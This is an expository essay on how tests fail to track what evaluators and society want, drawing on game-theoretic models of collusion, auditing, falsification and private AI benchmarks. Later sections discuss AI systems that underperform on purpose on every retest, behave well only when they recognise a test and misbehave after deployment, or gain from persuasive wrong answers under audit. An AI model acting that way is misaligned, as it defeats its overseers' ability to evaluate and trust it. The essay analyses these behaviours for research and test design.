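In this case, $370 = 210 + 400 - 2 \times 120$. Perfecting the test makes society's total worse whenever more than half of the test's errors cancel, as 120 of the 210 do here.

A perfect test would be unlikely to do harm if the errors it removed fell on applicants at random. The firm and society disagree about 40% of applicants, so about 40% of random errors would give the result society wants, and fixing them all would help society on balance. The perfect test does harm here because the errors favour good lawyers. Golf lessons could cause this pattern, and so could a law that stops the firm from asking about family background. Laufer and colleagues count a mismatch between $I_e$ and $P$ as error only where no regulator has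 intervened, because otherwise the mismatch may mean that the regulation is working.

All mistakes count equally in the 63% and 60%. With the perfect test, the firm hires 100 weak lawyers instead of 120, but rejects 300 good ones instead of 250. If hiring a weak lawyer does more than two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a good one, society is better off with the perfect test. With a driving test, passing a bad driver might well do that much more harm than failing a good one.

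The order of repairs also matters. If society persuades the firm to look for good lawyers but the firm keeps golf in its test, the same people pass and agreement with society stays at 63%. But the firm now counts 370 mistakes by its new standard, up from 210 by the old one, so an honest reform looks like a sudden loss of accuracy. Once the firm has made this change, every correction to the test also helps society, which was not true before.

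### When better information makes results worse

Something similar happens with real prediction tools. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) re-examined the hospital programme that chose patients by predicted cost. The data were artificial records that Obermeyer's team had built to resemble the real ones. One model predicted cost from 150 items, including past spending and demographics, and another used only the 128 items about current health.

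Extra information generally improves a prediction of cost. But at every programme size tested, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year.

An example from policing shows why. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police patrol heavily. It takes fewer offences to get the same arrest record there, so he has probably offended less than the other person. Yet he is more likely to be arrested again. If his neighbourhood has little effect on whether he offends, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrests (the proxy) but worsens predictions of crimes (the true outcome). Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that a model should usually omit a variable if, after accounting for the other variables, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the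 reverse. They also prove that the problem cannot arise if the proxy is the true outcome plus random noise unrelated to the information in the model.

Greater accuracy can also lead to worse decisions even when every firm wants exactly what society wants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) studies two competing firms that can each use their own judgment or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, but when both do, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes, and their decisions can be worse on average. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on this loss and concludes that it is "not that bad".

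### Three links of 0.8

The sets record only whether someone has a property, but most properties come in degrees. Correlations can show how strongly two quantities rise and fall together, so we can treat the gaps as three links in a chain:

- The first link runs from the score $X$ to the ability tested, $A$.
- The second runs from $A$ to what the evaluator wants, $V$.
- The third runs from $V$ to what society wants, $S$.

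Suppose each link has a correlation of 0.8. That is strong, since social scientists often regard 0.3 as respectable.

To find the correlation between $X$ and $S$, first put every quantity on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two quantities is then the average of their product. Start with the first two links:

$$X = 0.8A + 0.6U \qquad V = 0.8A + 0.6W$$

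$U$ is the part of the score that ability doesn't account for, and $W$ is the part of the evaluator's aim that the tested ability misses. Both are uncorrelated with $A$, and the 0.6 is there because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(X, V) = 0.64 + 0.36\,c$$

where $c$ is the correlation between $U$ and $W$. If these leftovers are unrelated, the score correlates with the evaluator's aim at 0.64. If they are perfectly opposed, the figure is 0.28, and if they are identical, it is 1.

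The third link works the same way. Write $r$ for $\mathrm{corr}(X, V)$ and $c'$ for the correlation between the leftovers on either side of $V$:

$$\mathrm{corr}(X, S) = 0.8r + 0.6\sqrt{1 - r^2}\;c'$$

If the errors are independent, $r = 0.64$ and $c' = 0$, so the correlation between the score and what society wanted is 0.51. The score then accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in what society wanted ($0.51^2 \approx 0.26$). In the worst case, $r = 0.28$ and $c' = -1$, so the correlation is $0.224 - 0.576 \approx -0.35$. People with higher scores would then tend to have less of what society wanted, even though every link is strong. In the best case, $r = 0.8$ and $c' = 1$, so the errors cancel exactly and the correlation is 1.

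The forum post *When is correlation transitive* proves the general version of each step. Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, takes a quicker route through geometry, treating each quantity as a point on a sphere and the correlation between two quantities as the cosine of the angle between them. A correlation of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees. Three such angles in the same direction add up to about 111 degrees, which is more than a right angle, so the correlation between the first and last quantities is negative. For three equal correlations of $a$, where $a$ is at least 0.5, the lowest possible correlation between the first and last quantities is $4a^3 - 3a$.

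| Each link | End to end, independent errors | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.34 | −0.73 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | −0.35 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1 |

Three equal links guarantee a positive result only if each is above 0.87.

Langford, Schwertman and Owens published the limits for two links in 2001, as an inequality that any three correlations must satisfy:

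$$\rho_{XY}^2 + \rho_{YZ}^2 + \rho_{XZ}^2 \leq 1 + 2\rho_{XY}\,\rho_{YZ}\,\rho_{XZ}$$

If two of the three correlations are 0.8, the third must lie between 0.28 and 1. If the two are positive but weaker, the third can be negative, as it was for the New York Yankees' 2000 season. Triples (hits that take the batter to third base) correlated with total hits at 0.526, and total hits correlated with home runs at 0.293, yet triples and home runs correlated at −0.096, according to Significance's *Correlation and causation explained*. Paulos (2010), in *Who's Counting*, explains that players who hit many triples are usually light and fast, while home-run hitters tend to be big and slow. The negative correlation depends on one unusual player, without whom it becomes 0.067.

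### Whether the errors are independent

The end-to-end correlation is unlikely to reach the extremes of −0.35 or 1, because the leftovers would have to be perfectly opposed or perfectly matched. But weaker relationships between them also have large effects. If the leftovers correlate at −0.3 at both joins, the end-to-end correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.27. If they correlate at +0.3, it rises to 0.72.

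Errors in different links might oppose each other. Suppose two learners drive equally well by day, but one spends her remaining lessons on the test centre's route and the other spends hers driving after dark. The first scores higher than her ability warrants and is less prepared for night driving, so the error in the first link works against the error in the second.

In the table of applicants, the errors partly cancel. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, passing correlates with the firm's aim at 0.54, and the firm's aim correlates with being a good lawyer at 0.22. If the errors were independent, passing would correlate with being a good lawyer at 0.12, but the actual correlation is 0.27. The perfect test of family background would lower that correlation to 0.22.

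*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes how errors in AI evaluation can be related. In one study, AI systems with higher benchmark scores write legal drafts with fewer defects. In another, lawyers who review drafts from the same systems catch 90% of the defects. Together, these findings seem to imply that the highest-scoring system will produce the best final work.

That conclusion holds only if the lawyers catch the same share of every system's defects. Suppose that the low-scoring system produces 40 defects per 100 drafts, mostly invented citations, and the high-scoring one produces 10, mostly omitted cases that nothing in the draft points to. The lawyers catch 39 of the 40 but only 6 of the 10. Overall, they catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%, and both studies are correct. But after review, the low-scoring system's work has one defect per 100 drafts, while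 the high-scoring system's has four.

Sometimes the links do not even connect. In another of Reynolds's examples, one study shows that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant material. Another shows that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from a product that retrieves its own material. Both studies are about "legal tasks", but neither would reveal that the product overlooks a decisive case in one request out of five. Reynolds recommends recording each study's system, cases, conditions, outcome and time period. If the end of one study doesn't match the start of the next on all five, the step between them needs its own evidence.

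Two tests can also agree because their formats are similar rather than because they measure the same ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that some with the same scoring format or task structure correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same ability. If an evaluator checks one multiple-choice test against another, any agreement between the two may therefore come from a shared error.

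If society's objective can be observed, comparing the scores with it directly is safer than multiplying the estimates for each link. A law firm that wants to know whether reviewed AI drafts are sound can check a sample of them. This gives the total error without assuming that the links are independent, although it doesn't show which gap to repair.

### Limits of the set model

The set model cannot always show which gap to repair either. Different gaps let Colin and Moira pass, but they are in the same class because the model has no set for ability. We could add a set $A$ of states in which the subject has the ability the test is designed to measure. This set would include Moira but not Colin.

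The model also treats luck as part of the state. Ruth on a calm day is in $P$, and Ruth on a nervous day is outside it. That is a reasonable way to describe a test after it has happened, but a ministry deciding, for instance, whether to give everyone a second attempt needs probabilities. In the earlier model of driving faults, a good learner who averages 0.2 serious faults per drive passes 82% of the time, and a middling one who averages one fault passes 37% of the time. With two attempts, their chances of passing at least once rise to 97% and 60%. The second attempt helps some good learners pass, but it lets through a larger share of the middling ones. The set model could include this only if we replaced $P$ with a chance of passing for each state.

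Passing is also all or nothing. If the pass mark were 60%, GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would both count as passes, which would hide the effect of the harness. $I_s$ is all or nothing too, since it excludes Derek and a habitual drunk driver alike. Correlations reflect differences of degree better, but they miss other things. For example, if an examiner added ten points to every score, many more people would pass, but all the correlations would stay the same.

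Finally, the model has no separate stage for the report. If an examiner writes "pass" for a learner who failed, we have to either leave the false report out of the model or put her in $P$, as if a lenient test had passed her. Another set, $Q$, could hold the states that the evaluator reports as passes. The Gujarat backchecks in effect compared $P$ with $Q$.

Adding $A$ and $Q$ would give six sets and 64 classes. A thousand applicants would average fewer than 16 per class, and an investigator would struggle to assign most of them. The smaller model is enough to show that an evaluator's aim can differ from society's, which is what Laufer and colleagues built it for. An investigator who wants to find the cause of a particular failure needs the extra distinctions, but can usually consider them one at a time.

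### Finding the cause of a bad result

Suppose the ministry suspects that the driving centre's results are wrong. Nora now joins Ruth, Colin, Moira and Derek as an example. She failed, but her examiner wrote "pass". The ministry can make five checks, starting with the report and working towards its own objective.

| Check | What it compares | Who it exposes | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside examiner marks a recording of the drive by the centre's rules | The report and the result | Nora | False report |
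| The learner repeats the test on the same route | The result and a typical result | Ruth | Chance (first gap) |
| The learner drives a route she has not practised | Performance on the test and the ability tested | Colin | Gaming by a subject (first gap) |
| The ministry follows new drivers through their first winter | The ability tested and the owner's aim | Moira | Second gap |
| The ministry follows them for several years | The owner's aim and society's objective | Derek | Third gap |

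Checking the gaps in this order avoids wasted effort. If the test revealed Nora's bad driving and the examiner lied about it, there is little point in asking why the test missed it.

Where no recording exists, the outside examiner has to repeat the measurement in many cases, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

The table is tidy because each learner has one known problem. In practice every check leaves some doubt.

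Retest results also depend on luck. A learner with a 37% chance of passing on any given day will fail two tests in a row 40% of the time. Regressional Goodhart applies to unusually low scores too, so the ministry should retest a random sample, not just the surprising failures. If Ruth is nervous with every examiner, neither retests nor new routes will distinguish her from someone who cannot drive.

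Learners may do worse on a new route because it is harder, so the ministry needs a comparison group. It could test both routes on some learners who trained elsewhere and so never practised the old one. If they do equally well on both but the centre's own learners do much worse on the new one, the centre's learners have probably memorised the old route.

Later outcomes are often missing for the people a test rejects. The law firm in the table can discover that 120 of the 370 people it passed are weak lawyers. It never sees how the 250 good lawyers it rejected would have done there, so judging by its records, the test's main fault seems to be leniency. The firm could find out how rejected applicants perform by hiring a few of them at random. A driving centre should not do the equivalent, because licensing people who failed could cause crashes.

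Even when outcomes are recorded, they may be poor measures. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) argues that the outcomes in an institution's records often differ systematically from the outcomes people care about. Moira might avoid driving at night, as some new drivers do, and so never crash. The accident figures would then make a daylight test look sufficient. When the true outcome is too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a smaller group, as in the earlier idea of taking one in ten learners out after dark.

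The second and third gaps are the hardest to tell apart, because outcomes show what a test missed but not whether the evaluator minded the omission. The best evidence is still how the owner responds if the ministry lifts the daylight rule, though that response can be ambiguous too.

A bad result can also have two causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose Colin's examiner had decided to pass him however he drove. Changing the route alone would not have stopped Colin from getting a licence, and neither would replacing the examiner alone. The ministry would have to do both, and if it did only one, it might wrongly conclude that it had misidentified the cause.

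Some of these checks are easier with AI systems. An evaluator can reset a model between attempts so that it retakes a test with no practice or memory of the earlier attempt, which is impossible with a person. The evaluator can also keep a complete log for others to mark. But a model that underperforms on purpose can do so on every retest and every set of fresh questions. If the test is meant to show whether the model could assist a serious attack, the evaluator can't wait for later outcomes to check the result, because the purpose of the test is to prevent such an attack. The evaluator has to use a simulated attack instead, which is another test with the same three gaps.

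## Models in which both subject and evaluator act strategically

The ministry can use the four sets to record that Derek passed and should not have, but not to predict what will happen if it doubles the fine for a false pass, because the owner and his learners may both change their behaviour, each taking the other into account. To predict that, the ministry needs a game, which lists what each party can choose, what it knows when it chooses, and what it gets from every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a combination in which no party would do better by changing its own choice alone.

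### Deals between evaluator and subject

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal in 1986) gave the classic model of three such parties. A principal owns a firm, an agent works in it, and a supervisor watches the agent. The agent knows whether the work is easy or hard, and the principal does not. When it is easy, the agent wants to pretend it is hard so that he can put in less effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the work is easy. He can hide this proof but cannot forge it, so the agent has a reason to pay him to hide it. Tirole's main point is that such coalitions can greatly reduce supervision and communication in an organisation.

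Put society in the principal's place, the evaluator in the supervisor's and the subject in the agent's. Let $V$ be what a false pass is worth to the subject, $F$ the evaluator's penalty if someone detects it, and $q$ the chance of detection. There is a payment that leaves both of them better off whenever

$$V > qF$$

Take a false pass worth 100, a penalty of 300 and a 20% chance of detection (all invented). The evaluator expects to lose 60, so any payment between 60 and 100 suits both sides. To stop the deal, society must raise the penalty above 500 or the chance of detection above one third. Other changes to the arrangement also matter:

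| Change to the example | Lowest payment the evaluator would take | Most the evaluator could receive | Does collusion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 | Yes |
| Penalty of 600 | 120 | 100 | No |
| Detection 40% of the time | 120 | 100 | No |
| Subject loses the pass if detected | 60 | 80 | Yes |
| Subject also pays a fine of 250 | 60 | 50 | No |
| Half the payment goes on keeping it secret | 60 | 50 | No |
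| Evaluator earns 50 for every justified fail | 110 | 100 | No |

The payment need not be a bribe. It can be next year's contract, as it plausibly was for Gujarat's auditors.

The last row is closest to Tirole's own remedy, rewarding the supervisor for producing the evidence that the agent wants hidden. This is safe in his model because the supervisor cannot forge evidence. But a driving examiner can invent a fault, and paying her 50 for every fail would give her a reason to fail Ruth on a good day. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, studies supervisors with soft information, the economists' term for findings that nobody else can verify. In its model, the cost of striking a corrupt deal depends on how much is at stake and how accurate the supervision is, so society cannot treat that cost as a fixed percentage, as the sixth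 row does.

In Tirole's model, the agent and supervisor make their deal after the supervisor has found something. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a deal made beforehand, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. In a driving test, the examiner would take a bribe to skip the drive, and so would have no bad driving to conceal. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this possibility when supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up.

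### Why a bigger fine may not buy more honesty

Much the same arithmetic applies when a subject lies without help. In Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, people report their own circumstances to claim a benefit, and an agency checks some of the claims. A person who falsely makes claim $k$ expects

$$\text{pay}(k) - p_k\,\text{pen}(k)$$

where $p_k$ is the chance of a check. One of their examples is Virginia's road tolls. A driver caught evading a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to \$100, so if the toll is \$5 and the state charges the full fee, evasion stops paying once the state catches one evader in 21.

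Das and colleagues show that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can only improve the agency's payoff and social welfare. But in their model the agency commits to a rate of auditing. An auditor who decides each time whether an audit is worthwhile will behave differently.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model such an auditor. Their subject is an AI "solver" that can gain $\Omega$ by giving a persuasive wrong answer. It receives $r_A$ if it behaves well or escapes a check, and $r_M$ if a check exposes it. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for exposing a bad answer, pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each check, and loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ when it checks a good answer. In equilibrium both sides randomise:

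$$\Pr(\text{honest}) = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}} \qquad \Pr(\text{audit}) = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

The solver's penalty appears only in the formula for how often the auditor checks. Suppose the solver gains 10 by cheating and loses 40 if exposed. The auditor gains 20 for each catch and loses 4 for each check, with no further loss for checking a good answer. The auditor then checks 25% of the time and the solver is honest 80% of the time. If the principal doubles the solver's loss to 80, the auditor checks only 12.5% of the time and the solver's honesty stays at 80%. If the principal instead doubles the auditor's reward for a catch, honesty rises to 90%.

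This is a warning about fines, but AI systems in training may never reach that equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it is unstable and therefore propose changing the rewards throughout training. They tried this on a small system in which one agent wrote code and another checked it, and report up to 52% fewer confident wrong answers than with the best method they compared it to.

### Random questions and disguised tests

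*Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) describes an examiner who draws from a pool of known questions and a student who can memorise only some of the answers. A small version has two questions, A worth three marks and B worth one, and the student can solve neither without memorising its answer. The student can memorise one answer, and the examiner asks one question. The examiner cares equally about exposing a student who doesn't know A and one who doesn't know B.

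If neither knows what the other will do, the examiner asks A a quarter of the time, because the extra marks make A more tempting to memorise. The student memorises each answer half the time, and the examiner finds a weakness half the time. If the examiner cared ten times as much about A, she would still ask it a quarter of the time, but the student would memorise it more often. So in this game, nobody could work out the examiner's aim from which questions she asks.

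The examiner does better if she can announce the odds of asking each question and keep to them. If she says she will ask A 26% of the time, the student does best to memorise A, and the other 74% of the time she asks B, which he has not memorised. Li and colleagues note that such commitment fits cases where the other side can observe the odds over many rounds. They prove that finding the best commitment is computationally hard in their general model, though in their experiments an equilibrium without commitment was easy to compute.

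An AI system that games a safety test faces a different uncertainty, because it may not know whether it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned system and, if satisfied, deploys another. Neither copy can tell which one it is. The evaluator gets 1 if the deployed copy behaves and −1 if it does not. We can assume that the system gets 1 if it misbehaves after deployment and 0 otherwise.

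A system that recognises the test behaves well there and misbehaves afterwards. If it cannot tell, it must misbehave with the same probability $d$ in both places. Suppose the evaluator deploys only a system that behaves well in all of $n$ independent tests. The system's expected payoff is then

$$(1-d)^n\,d$$

which is highest at $d = 1/(n+1)$. With one test the system misbehaves half the time, so even a perfect disguise leaves the evaluator with an average of zero. With nine tests the figure falls to 10%, and the evaluator averages 0.31. Disguise and repetition each help, but the calculation depends on the system being unable to detect any of the nine.

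### A test that needs some subjects to cheat

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) examines what test a regulator should choose when subjects can secretly fake its inputs. Its main example is a car maker with a "defeat device", software that makes an engine run cleaner during an emissions test.

Each car has a margin $s$, the amount by which it beats the legal limit, so $s$ is negative for a car that breaks the limit. Making a car with margin $s$ look like one with margin $t$ costs the maker $\gamma c(t \mid s)$. This cost rises with the distance between $s$ and $t$, and $\gamma$ sets how expensive cheating is overall. Approval is worth 1 to the maker. The regulator announces the test before the maker decides whether to cheat.

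If the regulator sets the pass mark at the legal limit, manufacturers of cars just over the limit will cheat to pass. The school that wanted children from homes with 50 books had the same problem, and raising the mark helps here too. Some clean cars then fall short of the mark and pass only because their manufacturers cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the regulator's best test must induce it.

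They illustrate the result with margins spread evenly from −3 to 2 and a cost of $\gamma d/(1+d)$ for faking an improvement of $d$. Their formulas give these results:

| Cost of cheating ($\gamma$) | Margin needed for the best chance of approval | Clean cars approved | Dirty cars approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 3.7% |

At the highest cost of faking, the regulator gets every decision right. The maker of a car that exactly meets the limit would have to spend 1 to fake a margin of 1, which is all that approval is worth, so no maker of a dirty car tries it.

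At 1.3, cheating costs less, and the regulator can't make up for this by requiring a margin above 2, because no car has one. Faking a margin of 2 for a car just over the limit costs 0.87 and leaves a net gain of 0.13. The regulator therefore approves such cars 13% of the time if they don't cheat, which is just enough to remove the gain from cheating. At 1, the regulator would have to approve some very dirty cars as well to prevent cheating, and it prefers to reject a fifth of the clean ones.

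A real regulator would struggle to defend approving dirty cars by lottery. Even the perfect result in the first row has a cost that the approval figures leave out. Half the clean cars have a margin below 1, and by the same formulas their makers spend an average of 61% of the value of approval on faking a better margin. In the working-paper version, Perez-Richet and Skreta acknowledge that the best test for the regulator may impose such a "negative social externality". If society counts the makers' wasted money, it may want a different test from the regulator's, even though the regulator wants only clean air.

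In a variant of the model, the regulator can observe how much a maker has falsified and discount the result accordingly. Observing falsification helps most when makers can cheat with little effort or expense. When cheating takes no effort or expense, it is the only way the regulator can learn anything from the test.

### Private benchmarks

AI developers can train for the tasks on a benchmark, and the benchmark's makers know only some of the tasks that matter. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this in a paper that shares its main title with Laufer and colleagues' and has the subtitle *Incentivizing AI Capability Coverage with Private Benchmarks*. Let $f(\theta)$ be the score of model $\theta$ on task $f$, and $\mu(f)$ the task's importance in real use. The evaluator wants a high average over all tasks, weighted by importance:

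$$u_E(\theta) = \sum_f \mu(f)\, f(\theta)$$

The game has three steps. First, the evaluator announces a rule, possibly random, for choosing and scoring tasks. The developer then trains a model to maximize its expected score. Finally, the evaluator draws the tasks and posts the result.

Suppose three tasks, A, B and C, matter equally, but the evaluator has tests only for A and B. The developer has nine units of effort, and its score on each task is the square root of the effort it spends on that task. If the evaluator publishes its tests, the developer spends nothing on C. If the evaluator keeps them secret and gives one at random, the developer has to guess which tasks have tests, and it may believe that C is among them.

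| Chance the developer gives A, B and C | Effort on A, B and C | Average score on all three | Loss compared with the best | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% (published) | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 1.41 | 0.32 | 4 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 4, 4, 1 | 1.67 | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| Equal chances | 3, 3, 3 | 1.73 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator has no test for C in any row, so secrecy works only as a bluff. The bluff works only on a developer who knows about C and thinks the evaluator might know about it too.

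Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator's tasks are incomplete, for any fixed, published test there is some set of missing tasks, with some importance, that stops the test from leading to the best model. In other cases a published test may do no harm. For example, if C needed the same skills as A, training for A would cover C too.

For the secret test with one random task, they bound the loss by

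$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi)$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is what the developer believes about the tasks, and $B$ is the largest difference between two models' scores on any one task. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the second row of the table, TV is 0.13 and $B$ is 3, which gives the bound of 1.6. The loss cannot exceed $B$, so the bound gives no information once TV reaches one quarter, as it does in the first row. Below one quarter, the bound can still be far larger than the actual loss, which is 0.07 in the second row.

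### Leaks, noise and the size of the test

A score based on one task is too noisy for a leaderboard. If task scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and the evaluator uses $k$ tasks, the variance of the average is roughly $\sigma^2/k$. But each round also shows the developer $k$ more of the evaluator's tasks, and the bluff wears off. With $|F|$ tasks in the world, Truong and colleagues bound the loss after $t$ rounds by

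$$\frac{4B\,kt}{kt + |F|}$$

With 400 tasks in the world, this bound reaches $B$ in the 67th round if the evaluator uses two tasks at a time, and in the fifth round if it uses 32.

A rising bound does not prove that the harm grows, because the bound allows for the worst case, in which the tasks the developer sees are nothing like the ones that matter. If the evaluator's tasks represented the world well, a developer who learned them all would train for the right things, and the loss would be near zero even as the bound kept rising. Only the bound can approach $4B$, although Truong and colleagues write at one point that the loss itself does.

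Their remedy is for the evaluator to keep finding out what its tests leave out, from user complaints, incident reports and reviews of coverage, and to shift the test towards those tasks. Each round it replaces a fraction $\rho$ of the test's weighting in this way. Old leaks then go out of date, and the evaluator can afford to reveal more. To choose $k$, they add the variance to the long-run bound, this time without the factor $4B$:

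$$L(k) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k}{\rho|F| + k}$$

As long as $\rho|F| > \sigma^2$, this is smallest at

$$k^* = \frac{\sigma\rho|F|}{\sqrt{\rho|F|} - \sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $|F| = 400$, $k^*$ is about 2.

The best benchmark size of two questions should not be taken literally, because the formula adds a variance to an upper bound on a loss, and the result depends on how tight that bound is. Putting back the factor $4B$, with $B = 1$, would lower the best size to 1. If the true loss were a hundredth of the bound, the best size would rise to 36.

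The paper's semi-synthetic simulation suggests that the bound is at least that loose. Truong and colleagues used real results from 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, to estimate eight underlying skills. They then invented a pool of 400 tasks, an evaluator who knew only the 90 tasks that needed four or fewer of the skills, and a developer who divided a fixed capacity among all eight.

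In a single round, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had sampled enough tasks came close to the best possible model under the secret test. Under the published test it fell well short, however many tasks the evaluator published. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss grew, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With correction, the loss rose and then fell. It never went much above 0.006, while the long-run bound at $\rho = 0.1$ and $k = 32$ is 0.44.

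The simulation therefore supports the direction the theory predicts and gives little reason to fear large losses from leaks. It cannot show how real developers would respond, since none took part. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks now follow the worst combination, publishing everything and seldom updating. They also report that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, so quick correction may be hard.

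All of this assumes that the evaluator serves society, so the third gap is zero. It also assumes that training really improves the developer's model on whatever tasks the developer expects, so the first gap contains only noise. That leaves the second gap, and the remedy for it, keeping tasks hidden, could widen the third. An evaluator that favoured one developer could choose tasks to suit it or pass it hints, and outsiders would find this harder to detect because they could not see the tasks. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability.

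### Whose welfare the models count

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, criticize most research on strategic subjects for considering only one party's welfare. Hardt and colleagues, for example, sought accurate decisions for the decision maker, while Kleinberg and Raghavan, in their effort model, sought real improvement for society. Xie and Zhang measure three kinds of welfare at once. The decision maker's welfare is usually the accuracy of its decisions. Society's welfare is the rise in people's real qualifications after they respond to the decision rule, with a separate measure of whether anyone becomes less qualified. The subjects' welfare falls whenever the rule underrates them.

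Suppose a borrower has a 60% chance of repaying. A lender scores her at 50%, which prompts her to pay off an old debt and raises her real chance to 70%. By these measures, society gains 10 points because she became more likely to repay, and she loses 10 because the lender underrated her at the start. A score of 60% would have been fair to her but might have left her chance of repaying unchanged.

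Xie and Zhang show that a rule is certain to be best for all three parties only under restrictive conditions. The conditions concern how much subjects know about the rule, how people's features truly relate to their qualifications, and whether the decision maker can choose a rule that matches that relationship. They propose an algorithm that balances the three parties' interests, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each party.

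Counting three kinds of welfare is not the same as allowing for three gaps. Xie and Zhang's decision maker and society agree about who is qualified. A law firm that prefers golfers could enter their model only through its more general definition of the decision maker's payoff, which they set aside in their experiments. The other models also leave something out:

| Model | First gap | Second gap | Third gap |
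|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perez-Richet and Skreta | Yes | No | No |
| Truong and colleagues | Noise only | Yes | No |
| Xie and Zhang | Yes | Yes | In principle |
| Das and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

### What a model of all three gaps would need

A full model needs a subject who can choose between learning and taking a shortcut, a test that leaves out part of what matters, an evaluator with its own costs and income, and a society that can act, for example by setting a fine. A small version of this model can use the driving centre as its example.

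A pass is worth 100 to a learner. Learning to drive costs 60 and memorising the usual route costs 20. Everybody passes on the usual route, but only those who have learned to drive pass on a new one. A new route costs the owner 6 more per learner. The ministry detects 20% of false passes and fines him 300 for each one it detects, so a false pass costs him 60 on average. The owner and the learner choose without seeing each other's choice.

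In equilibrium, the owner uses a new route 40% of the time and 10% of learners memorise the old one. A memoriser passes 60% of the time and nets 40 on average, the same as someone who learns properly. The owner expects to lose 6 per learner whichever route he uses. About 6% of learners get a false pass.

If the ministry doubles the fine, the owner changes the route just as often in the new equilibrium, but only 5% of learners memorise. An official who looked only at how often the route changed would wrongly conclude that the fine had failed. The owner could do better still by publicly promising to use a new route 41% of the time, if the ministry could hold him to it. Learners would no longer gain from memorising, so none would do it, and his cost would fall from 6 to about 2.50 per learner. Both the ministry and the owner would gain from a rule that binds him to the promise.

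None of this changes the second gap much. If night-driving lessons cost a further 10, no learner pays for them at any level of fine, because the test and the ministry's checks both take place in daylight. The measured rate of false passes is also the same whether or not new drivers can cope at night. The owner would have no reason to test night driving unless the ministry checked it.

Even this version treats the ministry as a single player with one objective. A fuller model would include officials who disagree about what makes a good licence, several centres competing for learners, and a ministry with its own budget and reputation to protect. Each addition brings payoffs that need measuring, because a modeller can produce almost any result with enough unmeasured payoffs.

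One response is to simulate the parties instead of solving for an equilibrium. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, by a group that includes three of the researchers behind the private-benchmark game, simulates model providers, users, funders and regulators. Simple rules govern the market, and language models play the strategic parties. When the simulated benchmarks switched from public to private questions, scores moved closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks and further from it on a few, depending on which abilities the private questions rewarded. The researchers offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses. Testing this one would require data on real users' satisfaction with models before and after a benchmark goes private.

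## When gaming a test is wrong

The ministry can use a game-theoretic model to predict how many learners will memorise the test route, but not to decide whether they deserve blame for it. Colin probably deserves blame, because he is now a danger to other people. Leila, the law student who learned golf to get past a biased firm, is harder to blame, although she also passed without having the quality the evaluator wanted.

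Laufer and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the evaluator. Their argument has three steps:

1. When we blame someone for gaming a test, we usually assume that the test serves a legitimate aim.
2. Some evaluators' aims are not legitimate.
3. So our judgment of the subject should depend partly on our judgment of the evaluator.

Whether gaming a test is wrong can depend on what the test is for. A medical student who memorises leaked exam answers does something seriously wrong. Few people today would blame a Black citizen who memorised the answers to a Southern literacy test, though he would have done much the same thing.

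The word "partly" matters in the third step because people other than the evaluator may also have a complaint, including rivals who competed honestly and anyone who will rely on the result. An illegitimate aim weakens the evaluator's complaint but not theirs. Accordingly, Laufer and colleagues conclude only that gaming may be justifiable when the rules were not designed in good faith, and that it may be unjust to hold the subject solely responsible.

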